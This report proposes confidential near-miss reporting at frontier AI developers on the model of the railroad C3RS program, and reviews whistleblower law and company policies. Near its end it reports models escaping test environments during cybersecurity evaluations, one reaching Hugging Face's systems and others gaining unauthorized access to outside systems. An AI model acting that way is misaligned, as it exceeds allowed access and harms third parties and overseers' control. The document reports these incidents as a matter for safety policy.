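# Confidential near-miss reporting at frontier AI developers, on the model of rail safety programs

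## What confidential near-miss reporting is and how railways came to use it

Confidential near-miss reporting is a safety practice in which employees tell an outside body about events at work that could have caused serious harm but did not. The outside body knows who wrote each report but does not tell the employer. It passes on an account without identifying details, and managers and workers then look for a cause and a remedy. American aviation has had such a system nationally since 1976, British railways built one in the 1990s, and several American railroads followed, starting in 2007.

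The American rail program is the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, or C3RS. Frontier AI developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) could use it as a detailed template for encouraging current employees to report safety lapses. Railroads and unions wrote down exactly what they promised each other, and government evaluators followed the first four sites for more than a decade.

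### What counts as a near miss

A near miss, which railroaders call a close call, is an event or condition that could have led to serious harm but did not. The planners of C3RS thought this meaning too narrow, because a small accident can also expose a weakness that will later cause a large one. The *Model Memorandum of Understanding for Participating Stakeholders in C3RS* (2005) therefore defines a close call as an "opportunity to improve safety practices" in any situation with the potential for worse consequences. Its examples range from lifting a heavy object, which is very common and sometimes causes back sprains, to a train running past the limit of its authority on track without signals, which is rare but could kill people. A slow collision that only dents the equipment also qualifies. The definition is broad, and a background paper attached to the agreement says each program still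 has to set its own threshold.

The case for collecting reports of near misses rests on the idea that accidents have precursors. In 1999 a train passed a red signal at Paddington in London and collided with another train. Investigators found that trains had run past the same signal on eight earlier occasions. In a 2003 feasibility study appended to the *Model Memorandum of Understanding for Participating Stakeholders in C3RS*, Patrick Sherry and Karen Philbrick of the University of Denver made the general point with a pyramid from the safety writer H. W. Heinrich. It has a few deaths at the top, more injuries below, and a wide base of near misses and unsafe acts. They warned against treating any particular ratio as definitive, but the argument depends only on near misses being more common than accidents and sharing causes with them. The causes were shared at Paddington, but they may not be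 for every kind of accident.

### Hotlines, whistleblowing and mandatory reports

The recipient of a confidential report knows who wrote it and can telephone that person for missing details, which is impossible with an anonymous report.

Many railroads had safety hotlines before C3RS, and the experience of one shows that a phone number alone does not bring in near misses. BNSF, a large freight railroad, set up its hotlines in the early 1990s. John Grundmann, a safety executive there, described them at a 2003 workshop (Saks, Multer and Blythe, 2004, *Proceedings of the Human Factors Workshop*). The lines had at one time drawn hundreds of calls a week on all sorts of safety and working conditions. Near misses accounted for one call every two to three months. BNSF had not designed the hotline mainly for near misses, which must explain part of the low number. The hotline was also not strictly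 anonymous, because an outside operator gave each caller a case number and could get back in touch. BNSF could not promise complete confidentiality either, because federal rules obliged it to withdraw an employee's certification once it learned of certain violations. Managers at two major railroads also told Sherry and Philbrick that hotline calls tended to lack the detail needed for follow-up.

Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to an authority, the public or a designated internal office, usually with legal protection against retaliation. A whistleblower typically accuses somebody else, while a near-miss reporter often describes his or her own mistake and may have nobody to accuse. Protection against retaliation does not help such a reporter much, because he or she fears ordinary discipline for the mistake. C3RS also excludes much of what other channels handle.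 Under the model agreement, the program rejects personal grievances, labor disputes and emergencies still in progress, and it gives no protection to anyone who reports sabotage or a crime of their own. NASA, which now receives the reports, presents the program as an addition to a railroad's existing safety programs.

Federal regulations require a railroad to file an incident report whenever an event crosses a set threshold of harm. Saks and colleagues note that the railroad's report may leave out the perspective of the people who were there. Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019) write in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, the final evaluation of the four pilots, that the resulting database recorded what had happened but not why. The database also excluded events below the threshold.

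### The problem in 2002

In 2002, researchers at the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety in the United States, noticed that accidents due to human factors had stopped becoming rarer. Human factors include crews' slips and rule violations, and conditions such as fatigue that make them more likely. The FRA's *Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (2008) reports that the rate of such accidents per million train-miles fell significantly between 1980 and 1985, but that the agency found no statistically significant decline over the following twenty years.

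Jo Strang, an FRA official, told the 2003 workshop that accidents and incidents of all kinds had fallen from 16,918 in 2000 to 13,926 in 2002. The stall was therefore limited to one category, where the agency suspected that better equipment and procedures could do little more. Falling totals also make patterns harder to spot, because analysts have fewer cases to study.

Crews knew a good deal about what went wrong in between, but they had strong reasons not to report it. Ranney and colleagues describe a command-and-control style of management that disciplined workers for safety violations. Locomotive engineers could also lose the certificate that allowed them to work. One workshop participant described the manager's position: "if I see that someone is speeding, then I have to decertify him." Others said that the threat of punishment led people to misreport events on purpose, so railroads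 pursued the wrong causes. Some managers also had a reason to stay silent, because their employers rewarded them for good safety statistics.

The law on workplace injuries had a similar effect. Most American workers hurt on the job draw on no-fault insurance, but railroad workers are covered instead by the Federal Employers' Liability Act (FELA) of 1908. The General Accounting Office, the auditor of Congress, explained in *Federal Employers' Liability Act* (1996) that an injured railroader negotiates a settlement with the company and, if that fails, may sue and allege negligence. Under the U.S. Code's *Contributory negligence; diminution of damages* (2023), a jury must reduce the award in proportion to the employee's own share of the negligence.

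If a jury values a conductor's injury at $1 million and finds the conductor 30 percent at fault, the award is $700,000. Each additional ten percentage points of fault assigned to the conductor would reduce it by $100,000. The conductor's written admission of forgetting a switch would therefore be evidence against the claim, and a manager's admission that the yard was badly lit would be evidence against the railroad. Workshop participants called the result the "blame game."

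FELA had a limited direct effect on near-miss reporting, because the statute concerns injuries and most near misses injure nobody. Its larger effect was probably on habit. Railroads and their workers had spent nearly a century learning to say as little as possible about their own part in an event.

### What the railroads took from aviation

Aviation had faced a similar problem in the 1970s. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly cleared the mountain.

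Accounts differ on why that warning failed to reach TWA. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the other airline had told its own pilots, but there was no channel for telling pilots at other airlines. Sherry and Philbrick attribute the failure to fear of punishment. The remedy addressed both possible causes. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines and licenses pilots, asked NASA to collect reports in its place, because NASA had no power to punish anyone. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on April 15, 1976, and had received more than 2.3 million reports by its fiftieth anniversary. Its designers wanted it to be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent.

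C3RS copied those principles closely but handles reports differently once they arrive. NASA's aviation analysts put reports into a national database and send alerts to whichever organization has the authority to act. C3RS removes identifying details from each report and sends it back to a team at the railroad where the event took place, which has to propose a fix. The closer precedent for this step is the Aviation Safety Action Program, a type of program introduced after NASA's, in which a single airline, its union and the regulator review reports together.

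Another precedent was a confidential reporting system that ScotRail, a Scottish passenger operator, developed with the University of Strathclyde in 1996. It became a national scheme for British rail after the Paddington crash.

### From a workshop to four pilots

In June 2002 the FRA formed a planning committee of railroads, unions and government agencies to introduce the industry to confidential near-miss reporting. The first obstacle was the railroads' fear that the FRA meant to impose a reporting system on them. The committee agreed to proceed only after the FRA assured it that each railroad would decide for itself whether to adopt one.

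The committee spent ten months preparing a workshop, held in Baltimore on April 23 and 24, 2003. Nineteen railroads and five unions sent people. They heard from airline managers and representatives of the pilots' union and the British scheme, then split into mixed groups to discuss whether anything similar could work for them. Labor, management and the FRA said openly that they had little trust in one another. Even so, every discussion group favored moving ahead slowly with a pilot program, and committee members admitted they had expected more resistance.

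The committee took two years to turn that goodwill into a written agreement. It had to decide which events would qualify for protection from discipline, how soon after an event a report had to arrive, and whether one crew member's report would protect the rest of the crew. It worked by consensus, and when a key party missed an important decision, the decision did not become final until that party agreed. The model agreement is dated March 30, 2005.

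Signing the model did not commit anyone to anything. Each railroad then had to negotiate its own implementing agreement with its unions and the FRA, setting out which events the program covers and whom it protects. At the first two sites, these agreements were 25 or 30 pages long. Finding willing railroads was also slow. Recruitment began in 2004, and the fourth pilot did not open until 2011.

| Pilot site | Start | Type of railroad | Eligible employees at the start |
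|---|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific, North Platte service area | February 2007 | Freight | about 2,500 |
| Canadian Pacific, Chicago area | April 2008 | Freight | about 350 |
| New Jersey Transit | October 2009 | Passenger | about 1,700 |
| Amtrak, selected yards | February 2011 | Passenger | about 1,400 |

The figures come from Ranney and colleagues, who also report that the organizers had hoped for 1,200 eligible employees at each site. Canadian Pacific fell far short. The evaluators later recorded fewer derailments at three of the four pilots.

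The program continued after its trial, and by 2019 it had eight member railroads. Two of the original four remained, but the two freight railroads had left, and none of the eight members was a dedicated freight railroad. The program still receives reports steadily. NASA (2026) counted 405 in April 2026, 405 in May and 419 in June, most of them from train crews and other transportation staff.

### One report from start to finish

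A switch is a set of movable rails that sends a train onto one track or another. If a train comes through from the wrong side while the rails are set for the other track, its wheels force the rails across and can damage the mechanism. Railroaders call this running through a switch, and the crew may not notice it. In one report that NASA published, an engineer returned from the day's first trip and learned that the crew was suspected of it. Much of the danger is to the next train to use the switch, which the damage can cause to derail.

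NASA's *C3RS and You* (2015) describes a typical case. A yard employee was helping to move three locomotives to a repair shop and had to set two switches by hand on the way. The employee was talking to the shop foreman about permission to enter while setting the farther switch, and afterwards was certain that both were set. The nearer switch looked wrong as the locomotives approached it. The employee stopped them, found that they had already passed it, and continued into the shop. The employee walked back only after that, saw the damage and called a manager.

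Suppose the employee now files a report. On the form, the employee describes the event and what contributed to it. The model agreement allowed 48 hours for filing, and most agreements today allow either 48 hours or three business days. Because anyone can see a broken switch, this is a known event, meaning one that management also learns about directly. Confidentiality cannot hide the employee's identity here, so the employee relies on the promise not to punish, which the implementing agreement has to extend to this type of event. A train that briefly went over the speed limit with nobody watching would be an unknown event, and the railroad would learn of it only through the program.

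The employee sends the report to the custodian, a body outside the railroad. In C3RS this has been a federal agency, first the Bureau of Transportation Statistics and later NASA. The custodian's staff log the report, send a receipt and telephone the employee to fill in gaps. If another crew member has reported the same event, they merge the two accounts. They then remove names and anything else that would identify the reporter, and send the record to the railroad's review team.

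The review team consists of local union and management representatives and FRA inspectors. Its members learn to ask "why" repeatedly, looking for causes such as fatigue, a misunderstanding between two people, pressure to keep trains moving at the expense of safety, or a badly written rule. In the repair-shop case, a disciplinary hearing could stop at the fact that the employee forgot a switch. A review team would be more likely to identify the overlap between two jobs, setting the route and negotiating entry to the shop, and might propose that crews finish the first before starting the second. (The employee drew the same lesson in the report, as a personal habit.) The team must reach consensus before it recommends anything.

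A local manager can make small fixes without referring them further. Proposals that cost significant money or change company policy go to the support team, a group of middle and senior managers who decide which ones to adopt and see that they are carried out. The original design had no support team, and the organizers saw the need for one only once the program was running. Three of the four pilots set one up formally, and the fourth left the job to one or two managers.

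Finally, the railroad tells its workforce what it changed, and NASA publishes selected reports so that crews elsewhere can learn from them. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Update from C3RS Lessons Learned Team* (2014), railroads in the pilot programs often publicized their changes so little that the program's value was not widely known. This weakens a voluntary program, because employees who never see a result have little reason to report again.

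### What an AI developer shares with a railroad

Near misses are worth collecting at AI developers for the same reasons as at railroads. Engineers and researchers can see a skipped test, or a safeguard that someone disabled for an experiment and forgot to restore, well before any executive does. The outcomes people fear most are too severe to wait for and learn from, and the person who knows most about a lapse is often the person who caused it. FELA does not apply to AI developers, which removes one reason for silence specific to railroads, although fear of other lawsuits could replace it. What developers lack is mostly institutional support. No regulator licenses individual AI engineers, so a developer needs nobody's permission to forgo discipline, but it also has no counterpart to the FRA to co-sign its promise and send inspectors to the review team. Its staff generally have no union to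 bargain over the implementing agreement or choose the workers' side of that team. Railroads could compare derailments before and after C3RS began, but AI development has no agreed count of accidents, so a developer would have to decide what to count before it could tell whether its program had improved safety.

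## What staff at AI developers can report now, and why some resign instead

Staff at the large AI developers have more ways to report danger in late 2026 than they had in 2024. California passed a law for them in September 2025, European protections were due to take effect in August 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published internal policies on raising concerns. Nearly all of these are whistleblowing laws or policies, which suit an employee who believes the company is breaking a rule or endangering the public but work much less well for an engineer who forgot to switch a safeguard back on and wants to report it.

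### What California law protects

California's *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Those that also take in more than $500 million a year count as "large frontier developers" and have extra duties. Outsiders cannot always tell which companies qualify. In January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal think tank LawAI, listed OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff published the same week, also named Google, Anthropic and xAI as companies subject to the Californian and European rules.

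Before SB 53, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already protected every employee in the state who reported a violation of law to a government agency, or to a manager or colleague with the authority to correct it. SB 53 greatly widened what counts as a violation. A large frontier developer must now publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, and it breaks the law if it doesn't follow that framework, makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or fails to report certain incidents to the state. If a company promised in its framework to run a particular test before every release and then skipped it, any employee with reasonable cause to believe this happened can report a violation.

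A narrower group can also report a danger when nobody has broken a law. These "covered employees," as the act calls them, are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI notes that the scope of this definition is unclear. A court may have to decide whether it covers only part of the safety team or extends to anyone who works on information security, since theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident.

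Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which FindLaw reprints in full, allows covered employees to disclose information if they have reasonable cause to believe that it shows a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They may take it to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, their own manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The company may not punish them for doing so or use a contract to stop them.

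The difficulty is the definition of "catastrophic risk," which Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* reproduces. The risk must be a foreseeable and material one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who has found a flaw in a safeguard can rarely tell how many people it could hurt. LawAI adds that all the harm must come from a single incident, and only from certain causes: expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. A cyberattack that a person directs with the model's help does not qualify, however large it is.

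### The anonymous process inside the company

A large frontier developer must also give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for disclosing such dangers and violations anonymously. Every month, the company has to update the employee who made the report on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it has to share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any whom the report accuses. It must also tell covered employees about their rights, through a permanent workplace notice or in writing once a year.

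The monthly update is a good rule. Railroads in the C3RS pilots often failed to tell their workers what they had changed, and no statute required them to. The quarterly report to directors matters too, because it makes complaints harder for middle managers to suppress.

The process has weaknesses that may discourage employees from using it. The company receives the report and investigates itself. LawAI notes that the act does not forbid a company from trying to find out who wrote an anonymous report, and that this is easier if only a few employees are covered. An employee needs only good faith to use the internal process but needs reasonable cause for a retaliation claim. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no remedy under section 1107.1.

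If a case reaches court, the rules of proof favor the employee. The employee has to show that the protected disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons." These rules give good protection to someone who accused a colleague or an executive, but probably much less to someone who reported their own mistake, because the mistake may itself be a legitimate reason. An engineer who admits to leaving a monitoring system off for a week could well lose if the company can show that it has dismissed other people for the same thing.

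The state can impose a fine of only up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, although an employee can also sue for damages. The act does not cover contractors. A California Assembly committee analysis lists their removal among the changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. LawAI considers the exclusion particularly serious because developers often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). A contractor who works full time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but few people would want to rely on that before making a report.

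### Europe, New York and Congress

The European Union has a binding directive and a voluntary code, the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from their models that the person has reasonable grounds to believe is true. They also promise to maintain internal channels for raising concerns and to remind workers of their whistleblower policy every year. The code's list of risks includes harmful manipulation, which SB 53 leaves out.

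The EU Whistleblowing Directive gives employees rights they can enforce. According to Kodama and Chen, from August 2026 it protects people who report violations of the AI Act, provided that EU law governs their employment contracts. It would therefore protect a researcher at a company's Paris office but not a colleague with a Californian contract. The European AI Office, which supervises these companies, accepts reports through an online whistleblower tool.

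European law also protects some disclosures to the press. An appendix to OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) explains that employees are protected if, for instance, the authorities failed to act in time on an earlier report or the employee reasonably believes that the public faces imminent danger. SB 53 does not explicitly protect employees who go public, even in an emergency.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so in December 2026 staff cannot yet rely on it. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, but with more detailed safety frameworks and a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days for reporting incidents. For now, New York's general whistleblower law is more useful to staff. According to LawAI, it covers contractors, does not require a violation of law, and applies to a significant danger to even one person.

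No federal statute specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Congress had passed neither by August 20, 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reviewed the proposals. Grassley's bill would bar employers from punishing employees for reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to national security, public health or public safety, with no minimum number of victims. The defense bill version would also protect contractors. Both would go well beyond California's law, but neither would protect people from discipline for causing the danger they report.

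### What the companies have published

A company can promise more than the law requires, and a near-miss program would depend on such promises. OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, in October 2024. It expanded the policy from three pages to thirteen in January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). (AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a nonprofit that campaigns for companies to publish these policies. Its leader, Karl Koch, also co-wrote the article on Congress.) Anthropic has published a policy only for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks. It keeps its broader whistleblowing policy internal.

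Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published their policies. Outsiders know about them mainly from codes of conduct and from surveys for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares developers. The table combines these sources with the two published policies.

| Developer | Who receives a concern | Anonymity | Protection | Outside recipient | Published numbers |
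|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ordinary work channels first, then the Compliance team | Anonymous line that allows replies | Ban on retaliation for good-faith concerns, including those of contractors | Any government authority, with no need to tell OpenAI | None |
| Anthropic (published for breaches of its scaling policy only) | A dedicated channel for those breaches; also an emergency alert system and a general forum | Anonymous channel that allows replies | Ban on retaliation for good-faith reports | Outside authorities | None |
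| Google DeepMind (policy unpublished) | Channels in Google's Code of Conduct | No anonymous channel with replies found | No-retaliation clause that includes the extended workforce | Outside authorities, according to its survey answers | None |
| Meta (policy unpublished; AI procedure in development) | For AI risks, a governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Optional in the planned AI procedure | No-retaliation clause in its Code of Conduct | Outside authorities, according to its survey answers | None |
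| xAI (policy unpublished) | Several channels, according to its survey answers | No anonymous channel with replies found | Some protection, for employees only | Government agencies, for imminent threats to public safety | None |

The entries for the last three companies are weak evidence. Survey answers are the companies' own descriptions, and xAI's answers are from 2025, when it said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that its policy applied only to its own employees. The institute also gives a zero wherever it has no information, so a zero may reflect secrecy rather than a missing safeguard. At least one zero looks wrong. OpenAI received it for anonymous reporting with two-way communication, which its policy describes.

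The scores in the last column are less doubtful. The institute looked for evidence that companies regularly measure outcomes, timeliness, anonymous reports, retaliation and reporters' satisfaction, and it gave all nine companies in its index a zero. An outsider cannot learn how many safety concerns employees raised at any of them last year, or how many led to a change. NASA publishes the number of C3RS reports it receives each month.

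### How OpenAI handles a safety concern

OpenAI's policy is the most detailed of those published, but even this fairly good policy is far from a near-miss program. It separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns." For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. An investigator then gathers documents, interviews people, and decides whether someone violated a law or policy. A manager agrees on any discipline, and the reporter normally gets an update within 30 days.

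OpenAI asks staff to raise safety concerns first in the ordinary course of work, because such matters need a lot of context. If that fails, or if they are uncomfortable doing so, staff can go to the Compliance team or use the anonymous Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. Compliance consults subject experts and can pass the matter to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or a committee of the board. It aims to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that this is "not considered a formal investigation."

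That is a reasonable way to handle a disagreement about whether a model is ready for release, but a poor way to find out why a safeguard failed. The policy does not provide for a group that looks for causes and proposes a fix, which is the main work of a C3RS review team. The nearest equivalent is in its provisions on misconduct, where OpenAI commits to considering improvements to related policies and processes after it has decided the outcome and any discipline.

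An OpenAI employee who reports his or her own lapse may still be penalized for it. The company counts only intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, which should spare someone who forgot a step. But its examples of security misconduct include bypassing access controls, with no mention of intent. Its definition of retaliation also excludes "honest feedback or performance management," so a manager could lower an engineer's performance rating for the lapse without this counting as retaliation for the report.

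AIWI found that OpenAI's 2026 policy fully or partly met eight of the thirteen recommendations AIWI had made on the earlier version. It also found that the text included no right of appeal and no commitment to the monthly updates or the quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires. OpenAI may provide these in practice, but an employee deciding whether to report can rely only on the text.

Anthropic has two features closer to what railroads do. Its *Voluntary Commitments* page describes a general forum where staff can share concerns and suggest safety improvements. The February 2026 update to its published policy added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Anthropic has not published any promise about discipline for staff who use either one.

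### The departures and the open letter

The best-known dispute over leaving a frontier developer was about what former employees could say. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he had to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or give up nearly $2 million in vested equity. He refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In its 2026 survey answers, OpenAI said it now uses non-disparagement clauses only where they bind both sides, and that its confidentiality clauses do not restrict reports to regulators. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024.

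In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns." They also argued that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them, because it protects reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. OpenAI had introduced its anonymous Integrity Line that April, according to the web page introducing its *Raising Concerns Policy*, but an internal hotline did not answer the complaint because the signatories wanted to be able to warn people outside the company.

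Not all later disputes ended in resignation. In January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned feature for erotic content in ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. A former Google DeepMind engineer has told a British employment tribunal that Google dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account. A project at xAI asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations, and staff who were uneasy about it leaked documents on the project to the press in 2025.

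More recently, the doubts have spread among staff who stayed. Axios reported in November 2026 (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

### Which grounds a near-miss report could carry

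A near-miss report must describe an event or condition that a review team can examine and somebody can correct, such as a test environment that had an open connection to the internet. An objection like "The company should not be building this" does not qualify, because no team of engineers and managers could settle that objection by asking why something happened.

Most of the stated grounds fall on the second side of that line. The open letter was about confidentiality and the limits of the law. The DeepMind engineer objected to a particular customer and use. Beiermeister's opposition to erotic content was a disagreement about what the company should sell, although her concerns about child safety could have included something a report could describe, such as an age check that minors could get past. The xAI project is a borderline case. Management chose to collect the recordings, so this was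 not a slip, but a review team could still have found fault with the consent form and proposed a better one.

The fears that Axios described are also mixed. Some concern whether to release a model or stop training, which is for the company's leaders or a government to decide. Others came from models that had proved hard to contain in internal tests, and staff can report each containment failure. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation in the summer of 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an employee had noticed the weakness beforehand, it would have made an almost ideal near-miss report. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee for warning the government.

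A near-miss program would probably not have prevented the disputes that made the news, and a developer that set one up to stop public resignations would be disappointed. The better argument for it is that it would catch lapses that nobody resigns over.

The public record may understate safety lapses. A departing employee with a confidentiality agreement can safely say that the company has the wrong priorities, but describing a particular failed safeguard is much riskier because the details belong to the company. People may therefore cite strategy even when a series of specific failures led them to resign. If so, a program that fixed those failures might keep a few of them, but nobody outside the companies can tell how many.

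The companies' own figures cannot settle the question either, since none of them publishes how many concerns staff raise or whether those who raised one later left. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and infers that reporting internally may raise the risk of retaliation. But if nine in ten whistleblowers report internally, they would make up nine in ten of the retaliation cases even if reporting internally did not affect the risk.

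Disagreement over strategy could also burden the reporting program. Railroad workers can take disputes that C3RS turns away to their unions. Staff at AI developers mostly lack unions, so they would bring a trusted new channel their objections to military contracts and release dates as well as reports of broken safeguards. OpenAI anticipates this in its policy, telling staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." A developer would need a separate route for such objections, perhaps to the board, or the review team would spend its time on questions it cannot answer.

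### Lapses that still have no safe route

In California, employees who report a developer for breaking SB 53 or its own published framework now have reasonable legal protection, but non-employees do not. The protection has gaps for reports of the more ordinary lapses that a near-miss program exists to collect.

Suppose a team shortens a safety test to meet a deadline, and the company's framework does not mention that test. No violation has occurred, and if the likely harm is below 50 casualties and $1 billion, or nobody can estimate it, section 1107.1 does not protect an employee who reports the problem. Even if the likely harm is large enough, an infrastructure engineer who notices it may not count as a covered employee, and a contractor has no protection under SB 53. All of them could still raise the problem internally, and in most companies that would probably go well. If it went badly,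 they would be relying on a company policy, and AIWI warns that such policies do not usually create rights employees can enforce in court.

According to LawAI, the act also does not protect an employee who warns, even internally, that a critical safety incident could occur, unless the warning meets the test for catastrophic risk or concerns a violation. Companies must report critical safety incidents, but most of these involve harm that has already happened. A near-miss report is by definition a warning that such an incident could occur.

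Employees who make a mistake have the least protection when they report it. No statute described here bars a developer from disciplining an employee for a lapse the employee reported, and OpenAI's policy contains no promise to refrain. Even critics of the companies have largely overlooked this omission. The Future of Life Institute judges whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria, including whether they protect contractors and how they handle the deletion of old records, but none covers whether employees can safely report their own errors.

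## Deciding which events staff should report

An engineer who finds a monitoring system left switched off has to decide quickly whether to report it, and needs some idea of which events the program covers. Railroads define those events in the implementing agreement, and two recent agreements define them differently. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Confidential Close Call Reporting System Pilot Program Implementing Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) set up a one-year trial for crews based at three terminals of Norfolk Southern, a large freight railroad. The agency's *Confidential Close Call Reporting System Implementing Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) covers a smaller railroad, the Rapid City, Pierre and Eastern.

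### Where railroads draw the line

Both agreements keep the broad definition of a close call from the 2005 model agreement. Rapid City employees can also report a dangerous condition they have noticed, whereas Norfolk Southern's criteria refer only to events the employee experienced.

The upper limit depends mostly on damage. The FRA publishes a dollar figure each year, and a railroad must report any train accident that costs more. NASA rejects close call reports about those accidents, which fall under the ordinary accident rules instead. It also rejects reports of any event that hurt someone or released an identifiable amount of hazardous material, whatever the repairs cost.

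This limit is easy to administer but somewhat arbitrary. If two crews make the same mistake of forgetting to set a switch, and one bends the mechanism while the other derails three cars, only the first crew can use the program. Crews must file within 48 hours, and they may not know the repair bill by then. Filing anyway is fairly safe, because neither railroad may use any part of a report to support discipline, even if NASA rejects it.

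The program excludes some conduct regardless of the damage it causes. Both agreements exclude the sabotage, crimes and personal grievances that the model agreement ruled out, as well as willful violations of safety laws or railroad rules, including drinking on duty. Norfolk Southern also withholds protection from anyone whose unauthorized use of a phone or other device caused the event.

Known events, such as a run-through switch, are eligible in both programs, but the employee must file with NASA and also tell a supervisor promptly.

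Neither program covers a violation that a manager or federal inspector watches as it happens, which the agreements call a real-time observation. A manager has to tell the employee about it within two hours. The programs presumably exclude these violations because the railroad already has the facts, and because an employee caught in the act could otherwise file a report purely to escape punishment.

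### Automatic train control and the moving boundary

Positive train control tracks a train's position and speed and applies the brakes if the crew fails to obey a limit or a stop signal. Before railroads installed it, an engineer's brief speeding on an empty stretch of track was an unknown event. Now the system can notify a manager almost immediately, which makes the speeding a known event, even though it is no more dangerous than before and the engineer's account of why it happened is just as useful. If the agreement does not mention the technology, the engineer cannot tell whether a computer's alert counts as a manager's observation.

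Norfolk Southern, its unions and the FRA tried to deal with this in detail. Under their agreement, the treatment of an engineer who goes too fast and files on time depends on how the railroad finds out:

- If a manager beside the track sees it and tells the engineer within two hours, the event is ineligible.
- If the system warns the engineer, who slows down before it brakes the train, the event is eligible, even if a manager received the warning too.
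- If the system brakes the train and notifies management, the event may be ineligible, provided the railroad tells the engineer within 24 hours.
- If the system brakes the train because of a hardware or software fault, the event is eligible, subject to the review team's judgment.
- If a manager finds the speeding a week later in the locomotive's event recorder, the event is eligible.

Each rule is defensible, but few engineers will remember all five after a long shift, and an engineer who is unsure has a reason to say nothing and hope that nobody checks. Rapid City's agreement has a simpler rule: only direct visual observation counts as real-time, and events that managers discover later from recordings remain eligible. That leaves some doubt about whether a manager who watches an alert arrive on a screen has directly observed the event.

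The word "accepted" has caused confusion. New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to state that NASA alone decides whether to accept a report. The FRA declined in its final rule on the program, *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors* (2026). It explained that a review team sometimes learns things NASA did not know, such as that a manager had watched the event, and may then find it ineligible. The FRA called this unusual, but acknowledged that, 19 years after the first pilot opened, participants understood acceptance in different ways. An engineer could therefore have NASA's proof of acceptance and still not be covered. An AI developer could avoid this problem by using one word for receiving a report and another for deciding that the event is covered.

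### What counts as known when everything is logged

This problem is worse for AI developers because their systems log much of what staff do, such as commands and changes to settings, as well as what models write during tests. If "known" meant "recorded somewhere," almost every event would count as known, and staff would reasonably conclude that confidentiality would not protect them.

A company can hold a record for months without anyone noticing what it contains. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times when Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

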